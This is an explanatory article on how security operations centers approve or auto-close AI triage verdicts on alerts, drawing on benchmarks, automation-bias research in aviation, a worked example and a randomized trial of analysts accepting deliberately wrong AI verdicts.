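# Rubber-stamping and wrong acceptances when security analysts approve AI triage verdicts

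## How AI verdicts on security alerts are approved or closed

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers, accounts and networks for signs of attack. Detection tools send it alerts about activity that may be an attack, but most concern harmless activity, such as an administrator running an unusual command. Triage is the first decision on each alert, either to close it or to pass it on for investigation or response. Junior analysts have traditionally made this decision, but many teams now give it to an AI system, usually one built on a large language model, that searches the logs around the alert and returns a verdict of benign or malicious. Some teams require an analyst to accept or reject the verdict before it takes effect, while others let the alert close with no analyst involved.

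The approval requirement helps only if analysts turn down the verdicts that are wrong. Security teams have little direct data on whether they do.

### One alert, from detection to closed ticket

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) works through a typical case from recorded test data. A user called rebecca.blake logs in to a mail server from an address inside the company network. The login triggers a detection rule, which raises an alert with a severity of 3 out of 15. In a working SOC, the software would then open a ticket to record the evidence, the decision, and who made it.

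The AI system pulls the login history and finds seven successful logins from one address in three minutes. A first component drafts a verdict of "malicious", with a stated confidence of 0.95, because the timing looks like a script. A second component, which receives the evidence but not the first component's reasoning, produces a counterargument that no logins failed or came from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting produces the same pattern. A third component compares the two and returns the correct verdict, "benign", so the ticket can close. If the first verdict had stood, the alert would have gone to a more senior analyst, who would have spent part of the day investigating normal mail program activity.

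A wrong benign verdict does more harm than a wrong malicious one, since a closed alert may get no further review and the attacker can carry on. Wrong malicious verdicts become more harmful when a team sets up automatic responses to malicious verdicts. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* gives the example of a malicious verdict that triggers the isolation of a machine from the network, which would disrupt the work of whoever was using it.

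"Benign" also includes alerts that nobody has explained. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier triage system, sorts the alerts that need no action into four groups: suspicious but expected behavior, a flawed detection rule, bad data, and insufficient evidence. A two-way verdict counts alerts with insufficient evidence as benign, along with the other three groups.

### Who decides, and what a click does

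In the most cautious arrangement, the AI drafts a verdict and an analyst approves it. Google describes a playbook (an automated procedure) that pauses for an analyst to decide whether to escalate or close the case. The analyst first reads a summary from Google's triage agent. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the summary gives a true-or-false-positive finding, a confidence level and an explanation, with a timeline of the agent's steps available underneath. The analyst then clicks once to send the case to a senior analyst or close it, and the alert stays open until then. The analyst is responsible for the decision and will be the first person questioned if a closed case later proves to be an intrusion.

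Approving a verdict can involve little checking. In an example from Google's guide, the analyst reads a summary that rates the alert a highly likely true positive, and then "You confidently select Escalate to Tier 2." The example has no step for opening the raw logs.

Other teams let the AI close alerts and have an analyst review some of the closures afterwards. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as malicious. It handles phishing reports and, in preview, some cloud and identity alerts. The agent works under its own account, assigns each alert to itself and tags the incident. To check its work, an analyst can filter for the tag and read the verdict and supporting evidence. The analyst can change the verdict by selecting "Change classification" and typing a reason.

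An approval step keeps an alert open until an analyst acts, whereas with auto-closing the alert stays closed unless an analyst reopens it. The closure is recorded under the agent's name, so responsibility shifts to whoever turned the agent on and whoever was assigned to monitor it. Microsoft advises giving the monitoring group permissions at least equal to the agent's, but leaves each customer to schedule any reviews. The performance figures Microsoft lists for the agent cover daily activity, time to triage and computing consumption, but not the number of wrong closures.

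Chen, Long and Wang (2026) describe a firmer version of later review in *REFINE*, a triage system they tested on alerts from a large company's SOC. Their design calls for sampled checks of auto-closed alerts, and a single missed threat in the sample triggers a rebuild of the instructions that guide the AI. They acknowledge that by the time a check finds a threat, the system has already dropped it. Sampling can also miss wrong closures, since a team that rechecks one closure in twenty has a one-in-twenty chance of picking any particular wrong one.

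In the last arrangement, the AI closes alerts it considers benign without human review, and analysts see only the rest. Mike Nichols of Elastic, which sells security software, calls the goal "Alert Zero" and describes it in SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026) as a state where only validated real threats reach analysts. Supporters of auto-closing argue that a hurried approval would have added little. The managers who chose the setting, rather than an analyst, are responsible for the result.

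Real products mix these approaches. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* suggests a playbook that closes alerts the agent labels false positives with high confidence, and sends those with low or medium confidence to manual review. Whether an analyst reviews such an alert then depends largely on the agent's stated confidence, which can be a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. The mail-login draft above was wrong with a stated confidence of 0.95. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports an experiment in which every small model trained for triage gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer.

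### Alert volume and adoption

Teams consider auto-closing alerts because they cannot read them all. Most figures on this workload come from companies that sell AI triage and have an interest in showing that people cannot keep up, so they are best treated as rough. Vectra AI's survey of 1,450 practitioners found that organizations receive an average of 2,992 alerts a day, down from 3,832 a year earlier, and leave 63% unaddressed (TechIntelPro, *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap*, 2026). A survey of 250 professionals for Prophet Security suggests a smaller typical load, with 74% of organizations receiving more than 50 alerts a day and just over a quarter receiving more than 500. Organizations in the survey leave 28% of their alerts uninvestigated (Davison, *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, 2026). Dropzone AI reports that 55% of alerts are never investigated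 or validated, and that only 2% of organizations say they fully investigate every alert (Kelly, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, 2026).

The surveys sampled different people and probably defined "investigate" differently, which would explain much of the spread between 28% and 63%. Still, they all show that many alerts go uninvestigated. Prophet's respondents said an average investigation takes about 75 minutes. At the average alert volume in Vectra's survey, investigating every alert would take about 3,700 hours a day, or more than 460 eight-hour shifts. This estimate combines figures from two surveys, but no SOC has that many people, so most alerts will get a brief look or none, however the work is organized.

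Adoption depends on what counts as using AI. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, surveyed 444 SOC staff and managers with money from sponsors. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have integrated them into a defined workflow. A separate SANS survey of 536 professionals found that active use of AI in security strategy had risen from half to 78% in a year, as Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports. The vendors' figures for the SOC itself are lower:

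- 57% of organizations with a SOC have deployed AI in it, in a survey for the vendor Crogl covered by TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026).
- 40% use it in day-to-day SOC work and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it, in Prophet's survey.
- 39% use it in full production, and 39% use it for autonomous investigations, in Dropzone's.

None of these percentages separates teams that approve verdicts from teams that auto-close.

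### How often the verdicts are wrong

Measuring the errors of AI triage takes two numbers, because a system can score very well on one and dangerously badly on the other. The three evaluations in the table below all tested the software without an analyst.

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, which replays four days of recorded company logs containing a staged attack. For each of 1,247 alerts, the AI must decide what to search for before closing or escalating it. They tested five common ways of organizing a language model's work and their own design, AIDA, which uses the drafter, challenger and judge from the mail-login case. All six designs used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Canale put the much newer Gemini 4 at the end of a simulated detection system modeled on Google's infrastructure. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models smaller sets of alerts.

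| Evaluation | Attack alerts called benign | Harmless alerts called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, best of five common designs | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 |
| Canale, Gemini 4 free to close any alert | 21 of 59 | 5 of 49 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5, second data set | 1 of 5 | 0 of 30 |

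The right-hand counts in the first three rows are calculated from the published rates. In those rows, wrong benign verdicts are by far the larger problem. The other four common designs did worse than the one shown, and the weakest dismissed 70.2% of the attack alerts.

Part of the reason is that the models tended to close an alert when a search found nothing, even though finding nothing in one place is weak evidence that nothing happened. One of the five designs, which chooses each search based on the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. A summary saying that the search found no related activity can read the same to the analyst approving the verdict whether or not the AI searched in the right place.

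AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one, and it cut the share of attack alerts missed to 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but the test was narrow, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of early scanning. AIDA missed all three alerts from a third kind of scanning and one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to conclude much from, but SOCs care a great deal about catching privilege escalation. On a second recording, where the attacks were more varied and only 6% of alerts were attack-related, AIDA caught 95% of the attack-related alerts.

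A stronger model does not solve the problem by itself. In Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it left 12 of the 39 attacks found by the detection stage with no open alert. Canale then improved the stages before the model and added a fixed policy that sends the riskiest alerts to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Over three simulated periods, the model's closures lost none of the 25 attacks that depended on it, with 5.8 false alarms a day. Over three new periods, its closures lost four attacks.

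Evidence from working SOCs is thinner. Chen and colleagues tested REFINE on real alerts in four categories, with 150 later alerts in each. It missed no threats in three categories and about a fifth in the fourth. Google says its agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and cuts a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds, but its announcement included no false-positive rates, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. In the SANS AI survey, 63% of practitioners described significant shortcomings in AI detection or response, up from 45% in 2025, and two-thirds said AI guidance had misled them at least once, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*.

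Accuracy figures from live SOCs usually measure agreement with people. In the REFINE test, the correct answers are the analysts' own daily decisions. Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* calls its measure "verdict alignment" with a human expert who investigates the same alert. Agreement is a good measure of accuracy if the person reaches a conclusion independently. An analyst who approves the AI's verdict without checking it raises the agreement figure without making the AI more accurate.

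### What counts as rubber-stamping

An analyst rubber-stamps AI verdicts when their approval does not depend on the evidence, so they are as likely to approve a wrong verdict as a right one. The term often implies laziness, but a definition based on behavior is more useful because the same pattern can come from an analyst who is exhausted, who has stopped caring, or whose screen shows too little to judge by.

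A single wrong acceptance, meaning the approval of an incorrect verdict in either direction, does not establish it. An analyst may check the logs properly and still accept a wrong verdict because the attacker left little to find. (Research on automation separates acting on an aid's bad advice, a commission error, from failing to act because the aid gave no sign of trouble, an omission error.)

A high approval rate doesn't prove that an analyst is rubber-stamping. On ALERT-BENCH, 19 of AIDA's 1,247 verdicts were wrong, so an analyst who reviewed them all without error would approve 98.5%. An analyst who approved every verdict unread would approve 100%. The gap would be smaller if both reviewed only the benign verdicts, because 99.3% of those were correct.

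A high approval rate does not prove that an AI system is good. Of the 1,112 benign verdicts from the best of the five common designs, 1,021 were right. A perfect reviewer would therefore approve 92% of the closures it proposed, even though it dismisses four in ten attack alerts. The rate is high because harmless alerts are so common. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* cites Microsoft's estimate that 90% of the emails people report as phishing are harmless. At that rate, a flawless analyst would approve 90% of the verdicts from a tool that marked every reported email harmless, although the tool would catch no phishing.

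A lower approval rate does not show that an analyst is checking the verdicts. An analyst who rejects one verdict in twenty at random, perhaps to look engaged, approves 95%, which is less than a perfect reviewer of AIDA's verdicts would approve, but is still rubber-stamping by this definition. Distinguishing these analysts requires knowing how each handled the nineteen wrong verdicts, and tickets in an ordinary SOC do not record which verdicts were wrong.

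## Missed attacks and wrongly accepted verdicts

Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s distinguished omission errors, where the software gives no warning, from commission errors, where a person follows its wrong advice. The distinction only partly applies to security alerts, but it helps show which mistakes an approval step can prevent and which ones a team is likely to hear about.

### The cockpit experiments

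Airlines had automated more and more of the cockpit to reduce human error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew modern aircraft with computer displays to see whether the automation also caused errors. They used the term "automation bias" for the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself.

Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other indicators that would also show a real fire. Virtually all of the pilots still shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

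Such flights cannot show how the pilots would have done without the display. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. The students focused mostly on keeping a circle on a moving target with a joystick. Each also had to press the right button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone, which happened 100 times in all.

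Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the map and gauges were always right, but that the aid could miss an event or recommend the wrong action. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong action for another six.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events for which it gave no alert, compared with 0.18 (3%) for the students without it. (Skitka's discussion reports 65% accuracy for the aided group on these events, but the averages give 59%.) In both groups, the experimenters counted pressing any button, even the wrong one, as noticing the event, so the students overlooked the missed events altogether.

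The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, or 65%, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its recommendations were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Like the pilots, they acted with more trust than they expressed, so asking analysts whether they trust an AI system is probably a poor way to find out whether they check its verdicts.

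Despite these errors, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The published averages show that aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than the others on the 88 events where the aid was right, but about six fewer on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. Wrong recommendations account for nearly four of those six.

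Skitka also tested remedies on 144 other students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no measurable difference to either error. Neither did telling students that they must verify every recommendation, or putting the word "Verify" on the screen beside it. Training that explained the two errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but left omission errors unchanged. That is a reason to count the two separately, since a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

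*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with that conclusion, because the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations.

### From gauges to alerts

Skitka defines a commission error as following an automated directive or warning without verifying it, or in spite of evidence against it. Approving a verdict that wrongly labels activity as malicious fits this definition well. For example, the software recommends isolating a laptop that isn't compromised, the analyst approves, and the laptop's owner can no longer work.

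Approving a wrong benign verdict is also a commission error, because the analyst accepted an explicit wrong answer. But the result resembles that of an omission error, because nobody acts and the attack continues. Whether a mistake is called commission or omission depends on how it happened, so the label is a poor guide to the damage.

| AI verdict | Truth | Analyst's act | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
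| Benign | Attack | Approves | Commission error by the analyst | The alert closes and the attacker carries on |
| Benign | Attack | None, because the alert auto-closes | Error by the AI, none by the analyst | The alert closes and the attacker carries on |
| Malicious | Harmless | Approves | Commission error by the analyst | A user loses access, or a healthy machine goes offline |
| Malicious | Harmless | None, because the response is automatic | Error by the AI, none by the analyst | A user loses access, or a healthy machine goes offline |
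| Malicious | Attack | Rejects | Wrong override by the analyst | The alert closes and the attacker carries on |
| No alert | Attack | None | Missed detection by the tools, and an omission error if the analyst had other evidence in view | The attacker carries on |

A missed detection is any attack that the detection tools or the AI did not flag. An analyst who approves a wrong benign verdict has therefore failed to correct a missed detection by the AI. With auto-closing, the same attack gets through without any analyst making a mistake. A team that switches from approval to auto-closing will see its wrong acceptances of benign verdicts fall to zero, whether or not it is stopping more attacks.

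It is unclear which of the students' error rates, if either, would apply to a wrong benign verdict. A benign verdict is explicit advice, like the recommendations the students followed 65% of the time. But a queue with hundreds of benign verdicts and a handful of malicious ones may work more like an aid that sounds only when something is wrong, and the students missed 41% of events when their aid was silent. The 1999 study did not include an all-clear message. A randomized trial has since measured acceptance of wrong verdicts among security analysts directly.

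The students also had gauges that were always right and always in view, so following the aid when it contradicted the gauges was clearly a mistake. A SOC analyst has no such reference and must search logs, which may be incomplete or consistent with either verdict. Under Skitka's definition, an analyst who searches properly, finds nothing to contradict a wrong verdict and approves it has made a wrong acceptance but not a commission error.

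Analysts may also have less evidence for checking benign verdicts than malicious ones. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, the five common designs made roughly as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, but four of the five retrieved fewer records before closing. An analyst who reads only what the AI collected will therefore tend to see less evidence for benign verdicts, where a mistake lets an attacker continue.

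Alberdi et al. (2009) studied omission errors with alerting systems in health care and object to describing them as "over-reliance". They argue that the word encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of the causes. The objection also applies to alert triage. If the summary shown to an analyst leaves out the record that would have exposed the attack, telling the analyst to trust the software less does not supply that record.

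### A thousand alerts

Suppose, with invented figures, that a SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a week, and 20 of them each come from a different attack. The AI labels 16 of these malicious and four benign. It also labels 10 of the 980 harmless alerts malicious. Three other attacks raise no alert. Analysts accept all of the right verdicts and half of the wrong ones, and every malicious verdict they accept triggers a lockout or an isolation.

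The AI then gives 26 malicious verdicts, 10 of them wrong, and 974 benign verdicts, four of them wrong. The table shows the results when analysts approve every verdict, when they approve only malicious verdicts, and when every verdict takes effect without approval.

| Count | Approval of every verdict | Approval of malicious verdicts only | No approval step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by analysts | 1,000 | 26 | 0 |
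| Wrong acceptances (commission errors) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Attacks that go unanswered, out of 23 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Unanswered attacks that no analyst saw | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrongful lockouts and isolations | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An unanswered attack that no analyst saw counts as an omission error only if someone on the team could see other evidence of it. Usually nobody can, so the number of omission errors is close to zero in every column.

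When analysts approve every verdict, they catch two attacks that the AI would have closed and prevent five wrongful lockouts. Five attacks still go unanswered because analysts approve the closure of two and the other three never reach the queue. Counting analysts' mistakes is a poor way to compare the arrangements, since having no approval step leads to the fewest such mistakes but does the most harm.

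Analysts must review 974 benign verdicts to recover two attacks, or 487 per attack, but only about five malicious verdicts to prevent each wrongful lockout. If they reviewed only malicious verdicts, they would make 97% fewer decisions and still prevent the same lockouts, but they would miss both attacks. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the two attackers would have done, which error counts don't measure.

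The gain in caught attacks also depends on the example's assumption that analysts never reject a correct verdict. If they wrongly rejected just two of the 16 correct malicious verdicts, the approval step would let through as many attacks as it recovered, erasing the gain. If analysts accepted wrong verdicts as often as Skitka's students followed wrong recommendations, about nine of the 14 wrong verdicts would stand instead of seven. Students in a flight simulation are weak evidence about analysts reading logs, so this figure only illustrates how the result changes with the acceptance rate.

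Assuming one alert per attack is a simplification, because a real attack often raises several, and closing one does not hide the attack if another stays open. Canale therefore counts closed attack alerts separately from lost attacks, which are those with no alert left open. When Gemini 4 was free to close any alert, the share of attacks it lost was smaller than the share of attack alerts it closed. Likewise, an analyst who wrongly accepts a benign verdict does not always miss the attack.

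The figure of three attacks without an alert may be too low. In the three simulated periods where the model's closures lost no attacks, Canale's complete system still kept only 61% of them, so the other 39% had been lost before any verdict. The system detected only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had set aside while tuning it. An approval step cannot help with such missed attacks because there is no verdict to approve.

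A team can miss fewer attacks by making its detection tools more sensitive, but this produces more alerts. In Canale's simulation, a simple set of rules matching known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks and raised 4,640 false alarms a day. That many false alarms would bring back the workload that leads teams to use AI triage.

### Which mistakes come to light

People notice quickly when they cannot log in. The security firm Field Effect (2025) reports that Microsoft's Entra identity service began flagging passwords as leaked and locking the accounts on the evening of April 18, 2025. A company that manages accounts for other businesses had about a third of them locked within an hour, according to TechNadu's *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout*, which drew on administrators' forum posts.

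Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes finding a blocked account on a Saturday morning and starting to trace the cause. Administrators pointed out online that the affected passwords were not used anywhere else. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, Microsoft attributed the lockouts to alerts it had generated by mistake.

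No analyst had approved these lockouts, and there were so many that the mistake was obvious. If an analyst wrongly isolated a single laptop, it would attract far less attention, but the laptop's owner would probably call the help desk the same day.

An attacker won't report that an alert was wrongly closed, so the team finds out when someone discovers the intrusion by another route, which can take a long time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions the company investigated for clients in 2025. The median intrusion had lasted 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT worker operations, and cases involving a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days.

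Victims often learned of the attack from someone else. An outside organization told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers told them 44% of the time.

These figures cover all kinds of intrusions, including ones that may never have raised an alert, and leave out any that remain undiscovered. They indicate how long an attacker can stay hidden, but they do not measure the delay after a wrong closure. A patient attacker can realistically stay silent for months, while one planning to demand a ransom will usually make contact much sooner. Wei and colleagues cite a longer figure from IBM, 241 days, which includes the time needed to contain the breach as well as find it.

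Serious harm can begin long before anyone discovers a missed attack. Some attackers break in by simple means, such as a malicious advertisement, and hand their access to a second group that does the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median time to hand-off of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. An analyst who rechecks a sample of closed alerts the next morning would be too late to prevent the hand-off but might still limit the damage.

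Learning theorists call one-sided feedback "apple tasting", after a sorter who finds out whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. In the model in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a learner labels each item 1 or 0 and receives the true label only after a 1. After a 0, it records a star instead, so its history of the task differs from the true one.

A SOC is in much the same position if 1 stands for malicious and 0 for benign. It investigates the alerts it calls malicious, so it learns whether it was right, but it usually doesn't learn this about the alerts it calls benign because it closes them. Unlike the learner in the model, it can reopen a closed alert to check, and it may eventually hear about a breach from outside.

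In the invented example, a team with no approval step could receive ten complaints about wrongful lockouts and none about the four attacks that the AI closed. From its own records, the team would conclude that the AI never misses an attack and gives malicious verdicts slightly too often. The team would naturally respond by making the AI less likely to give malicious verdicts, and more attacks would then get through.

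An approval step improves these records but can also add false entries to them. In the example, analysts override two of the four wrong benign verdicts, so the team learns of those two. The other two enter the records as harmless activity confirmed by an analyst. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research in the area, describes how confirmed false positives can feed back into the detection rules to suppress similar alerts. If one of those confirmations was wrong, the team might not receive an alert the next time the attacker does the same thing. The survey found no formal, auditable method for feeding later outcomes back into the rules without creating such blind spots.

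The Hacker News (2026) makes a related argument using data from Intezer, which sells AI triage. When nobody investigates low-severity alerts, the threats among them stay hidden and nobody corrects the rules that failed. The article proposes that AI investigate every alert, as Intezer's system did for 25 million alerts with a stated accuracy of 98%. This would help with alerts that people now ignore, but an attack that the AI wrongly closes would stay as hidden as one in an alert that nobody opened. A 2% error rate on 25 million alerts means 500,000 wrong verdicts, and the accuracy figure does not show how many of those were missed attacks and how many were false alarms.

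Even when a team discovers a breach, it may be unable to trace the breach to the alert it closed. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs, but the median espionage case lasts longer. By the time the team discovers such a case, the ticket may still show the verdict and who approved it, but the logs that could show whether the analyst should have caught the mistake will be gone.

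## A randomized trial in which some AI verdicts were wrong

An experimenter who deliberately puts wrong verdicts in the queue knows which ones they are, as a working SOC does not, and can count how many of them analysts accept. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, did this with 167 professional security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested Microsoft's own agent for judging suspicious emails that employees report. Arguments both for and against the approval step rely on the results.

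### Two wrong verdicts in every queue

Bono began with a random sample of 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders identified 11 as malicious and 82 as harmless. The agent's verdicts on all 93 were correct, so Bono had to create some wrong ones to see how analysts handle its mistakes.

To create a wrong benign verdict, Bono took a real phishing email, switched the agent's verdict to non-malicious, and replaced the explanation with one from a similar harmless email. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation from a genuine Microsoft 365 email. In a typical benign explanation, the agent writes that the sender's branding looks normal and that the analysis found no sign of phishing, which could also describe a well-made fake. Bono made ten wrong benign verdicts this way, and five wrong malicious ones by a method the paper describes only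 as similar. For both kinds, Bono checked that nothing in the borrowed explanation obviously conflicted with the email.

Each analyst received a queue of 25 emails. Four attacks and 19 harmless emails had correct verdicts, one attack had a seeded benign verdict, and one harmless email had a seeded malicious verdict. For each email the analyst could open a folder with a screenshot, the full text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages, and safe copies of any attachments. The analyst then chose malicious or non-malicious and could not go back.

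Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open its explanation as a text file in the folder. The five emails with malicious verdicts came first, followed by the 20 with benign verdicts.
- The Blind group (59 analysts) had the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had sorted the queue.

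An analyst who accepts a wrong verdict may have trusted the AI too much or may have found the email confusing. The Control group makes the trial especially useful because it judged the same kinds of email without seeing any verdict, so its mistakes show how confusing the emails were on their own.

Bono told the Aware group how accurate the agent was: "Malicious verdicts are 80% correct; Not Malicious verdicts are 95% correct." Both figures were exact for this queue, where four of the five malicious verdicts and 19 of the 20 benign ones were right. Without this statement, analysts using the agent for the first time would have had to guess its accuracy, and their guesses would have varied widely.

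Pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. Analysts earned four points for each attack they identified and one for each harmless email, to reflect the greater harm of a missed attack. Bono calculated each analyst's percentile for points and for speed, and multiplied the two. The top tenth earned $85, the next tenth $70 and the next $55. Everyone else who made an honest effort earned $35. Careful checking could therefore lower an analyst's pay, because someone at the 90th percentile for points and the 20th for speed would rank below someone at the 50th percentile for both.

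### How often analysts accepted them

The table gives the share of judgments that agreed with the AI's verdict, which the Control group never saw. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if seeing the verdicts had no effect.

| Email and AI verdict | Aware group | Control group | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly called malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 points | 0.367 |
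| Harmless, correctly called benign | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 54% | 48% | 6 points | 0.568 |
| Attack, wrongly called benign | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 0.001 |

The last row is the most direct evidence available on wrong acceptances by security analysts. The percentages correspond to 26 of the 56 analysts in the Aware group and 9 of the 52 in the Control group. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups are too small to measure it precisely. A standard calculation from these counts gives a range of 12 to 46 percentage points for the true effect.

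The analysts' 46% error rate falls between the 41% for omissions and 65% for commissions among Skitka's aided students. But the analysts' task was harder. Without AI, they still missed 17% of these attacks, while students without the aid missed almost none of the events that it failed to announce to the others.

The same willingness to accept benign verdicts also prevented many false alarms. The Control group called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, and the Aware group 14%. Multiplying the published rates by the number of emails of each kind gives about seven false alarms per queue in the Control group and about three in the Aware group. Both groups missed an average of just under one of the five attacks.

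In this trial, the AI cut false alarms by more than half and left the number of missed attacks about the same, but it changed which attacks got through. The AI had wrongly labeled as benign about half of the attacks that Aware analysts missed, compared with about a fifth of those the Control group missed. This would matter a great deal if attackers learned to write emails that the AI labels benign, because analysts who see its verdict are worse at catching them.

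These results do not show that the Aware group as a whole was rubber-stamping. Its analysts accepted 86% of correct benign verdicts and 46% of wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. The Control group, going by the emails alone, called 65% of the harmless emails and 17% of the attacks harmless, a gap of 48 points. For emails with malicious verdicts, the gap between attacks and harmless emails was 34 points in both groups. Analysts who saw the verdicts could still tell attacks from harmless emails about as well as those who did not, but a benign verdict made them much more likely to call an email harmless, whether or not it was an attack.

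### The claim about malicious verdicts

Bono concludes that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts, because Aware analysts accepted wrong malicious verdicts about as often as the Control group made the same mistake unaided, and because Aware analysts spent more time on malicious emails.

The error rates count in favor of the claim. If every Aware analyst had approved malicious verdicts without looking, all 56 would have accepted the wrong one, but only 30 did. In the Control group, 25 of 52 made the same mistake without AI.

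But each analyst saw only one wrong malicious verdict, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate tendency to defer to malicious verdicts. By the same standard calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a 13-point reduction in errors to a 24-point increase. An effect would have to be about 26 points, nearly as large as the one Bono found for benign verdicts, for a trial of this size to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

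The group averages are also consistent with some analysts having rubber-stamped everything. The table compares the rates Bono observed with those expected if a third of the Aware group had approved every verdict unread and the rest had judged as the Control group did.

| Verdicts accepted | Observed in the Aware group | If a third approved everything |
|---|---|---|
| Correct malicious | 88% | 88% |
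| Wrong malicious | 54% | 65% |
| Correct benign | 86% | 77% |
| Wrong benign | 46% | 45% |

The invented figures come surprisingly close to the actual results. The largest mismatch is for wrong malicious verdicts, where the scenario predicts about 37 acceptances and there were 30, a shortfall that chance could produce in a group of 56. Similar averages could also arise if everyone relied on the AI a little. Individual analysts' answers would help to decide between these explanations, since anyone who agreed with all 25 verdicts would stand out, but Bono reports only averages.

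Analysts may not have treated the two kinds of wrong verdict differently. The effect was 29 points for benign verdicts and about 5 for malicious ones before rounding, a gap of about 24 points. If each analyst's two answers were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in fifteen, which most researchers would call suggestive. The trial is commonly read as showing that analysts defer to benign verdicts but not to malicious ones. The evidence that they defer to benign verdicts is stronger than the evidence that they treat the two kinds differently.

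Differences between the emails may explain part of the contrast. Control analysts, who worked without the AI, misjudged 48% of the harmless emails chosen for seeded malicious verdicts, compared with 35% of the other harmless emails. The chosen emails apparently looked more suspicious, so a wrong verdict could mislead fewer analysts. On the malicious emails chosen for seeded benign verdicts, 83% of control analysts were right, so a wrong verdict could mislead far more of them.

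Whether or not these analysts examined every malicious verdict carefully, they accepted 54% of the wrong ones. That rate may matter more than its cause to a team deciding whether to rely on approval. If the same rate held in a SOC where approval triggers a response, most of the wrongful responses would go ahead.

### What the time figures can show

Bono's other evidence is that Aware analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group did. The table behind this figure has a problem with its units. It lists the Aware group's average time per email as 2.8 seconds for malicious emails, 1.8 seconds for harmless ones and 50.5 seconds for the full set, but the average for the full set must fall between the other two.

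The numbers make sense as minutes. Five emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 at 1.8 minutes come to 50 minutes, which is close to 50.5. The Control group's figures are consistent in the same way. Analysts therefore probably spent about two minutes on each email and a little under an hour on the whole queue. The 53% is a ratio, so the mislabeled unit does not affect it.

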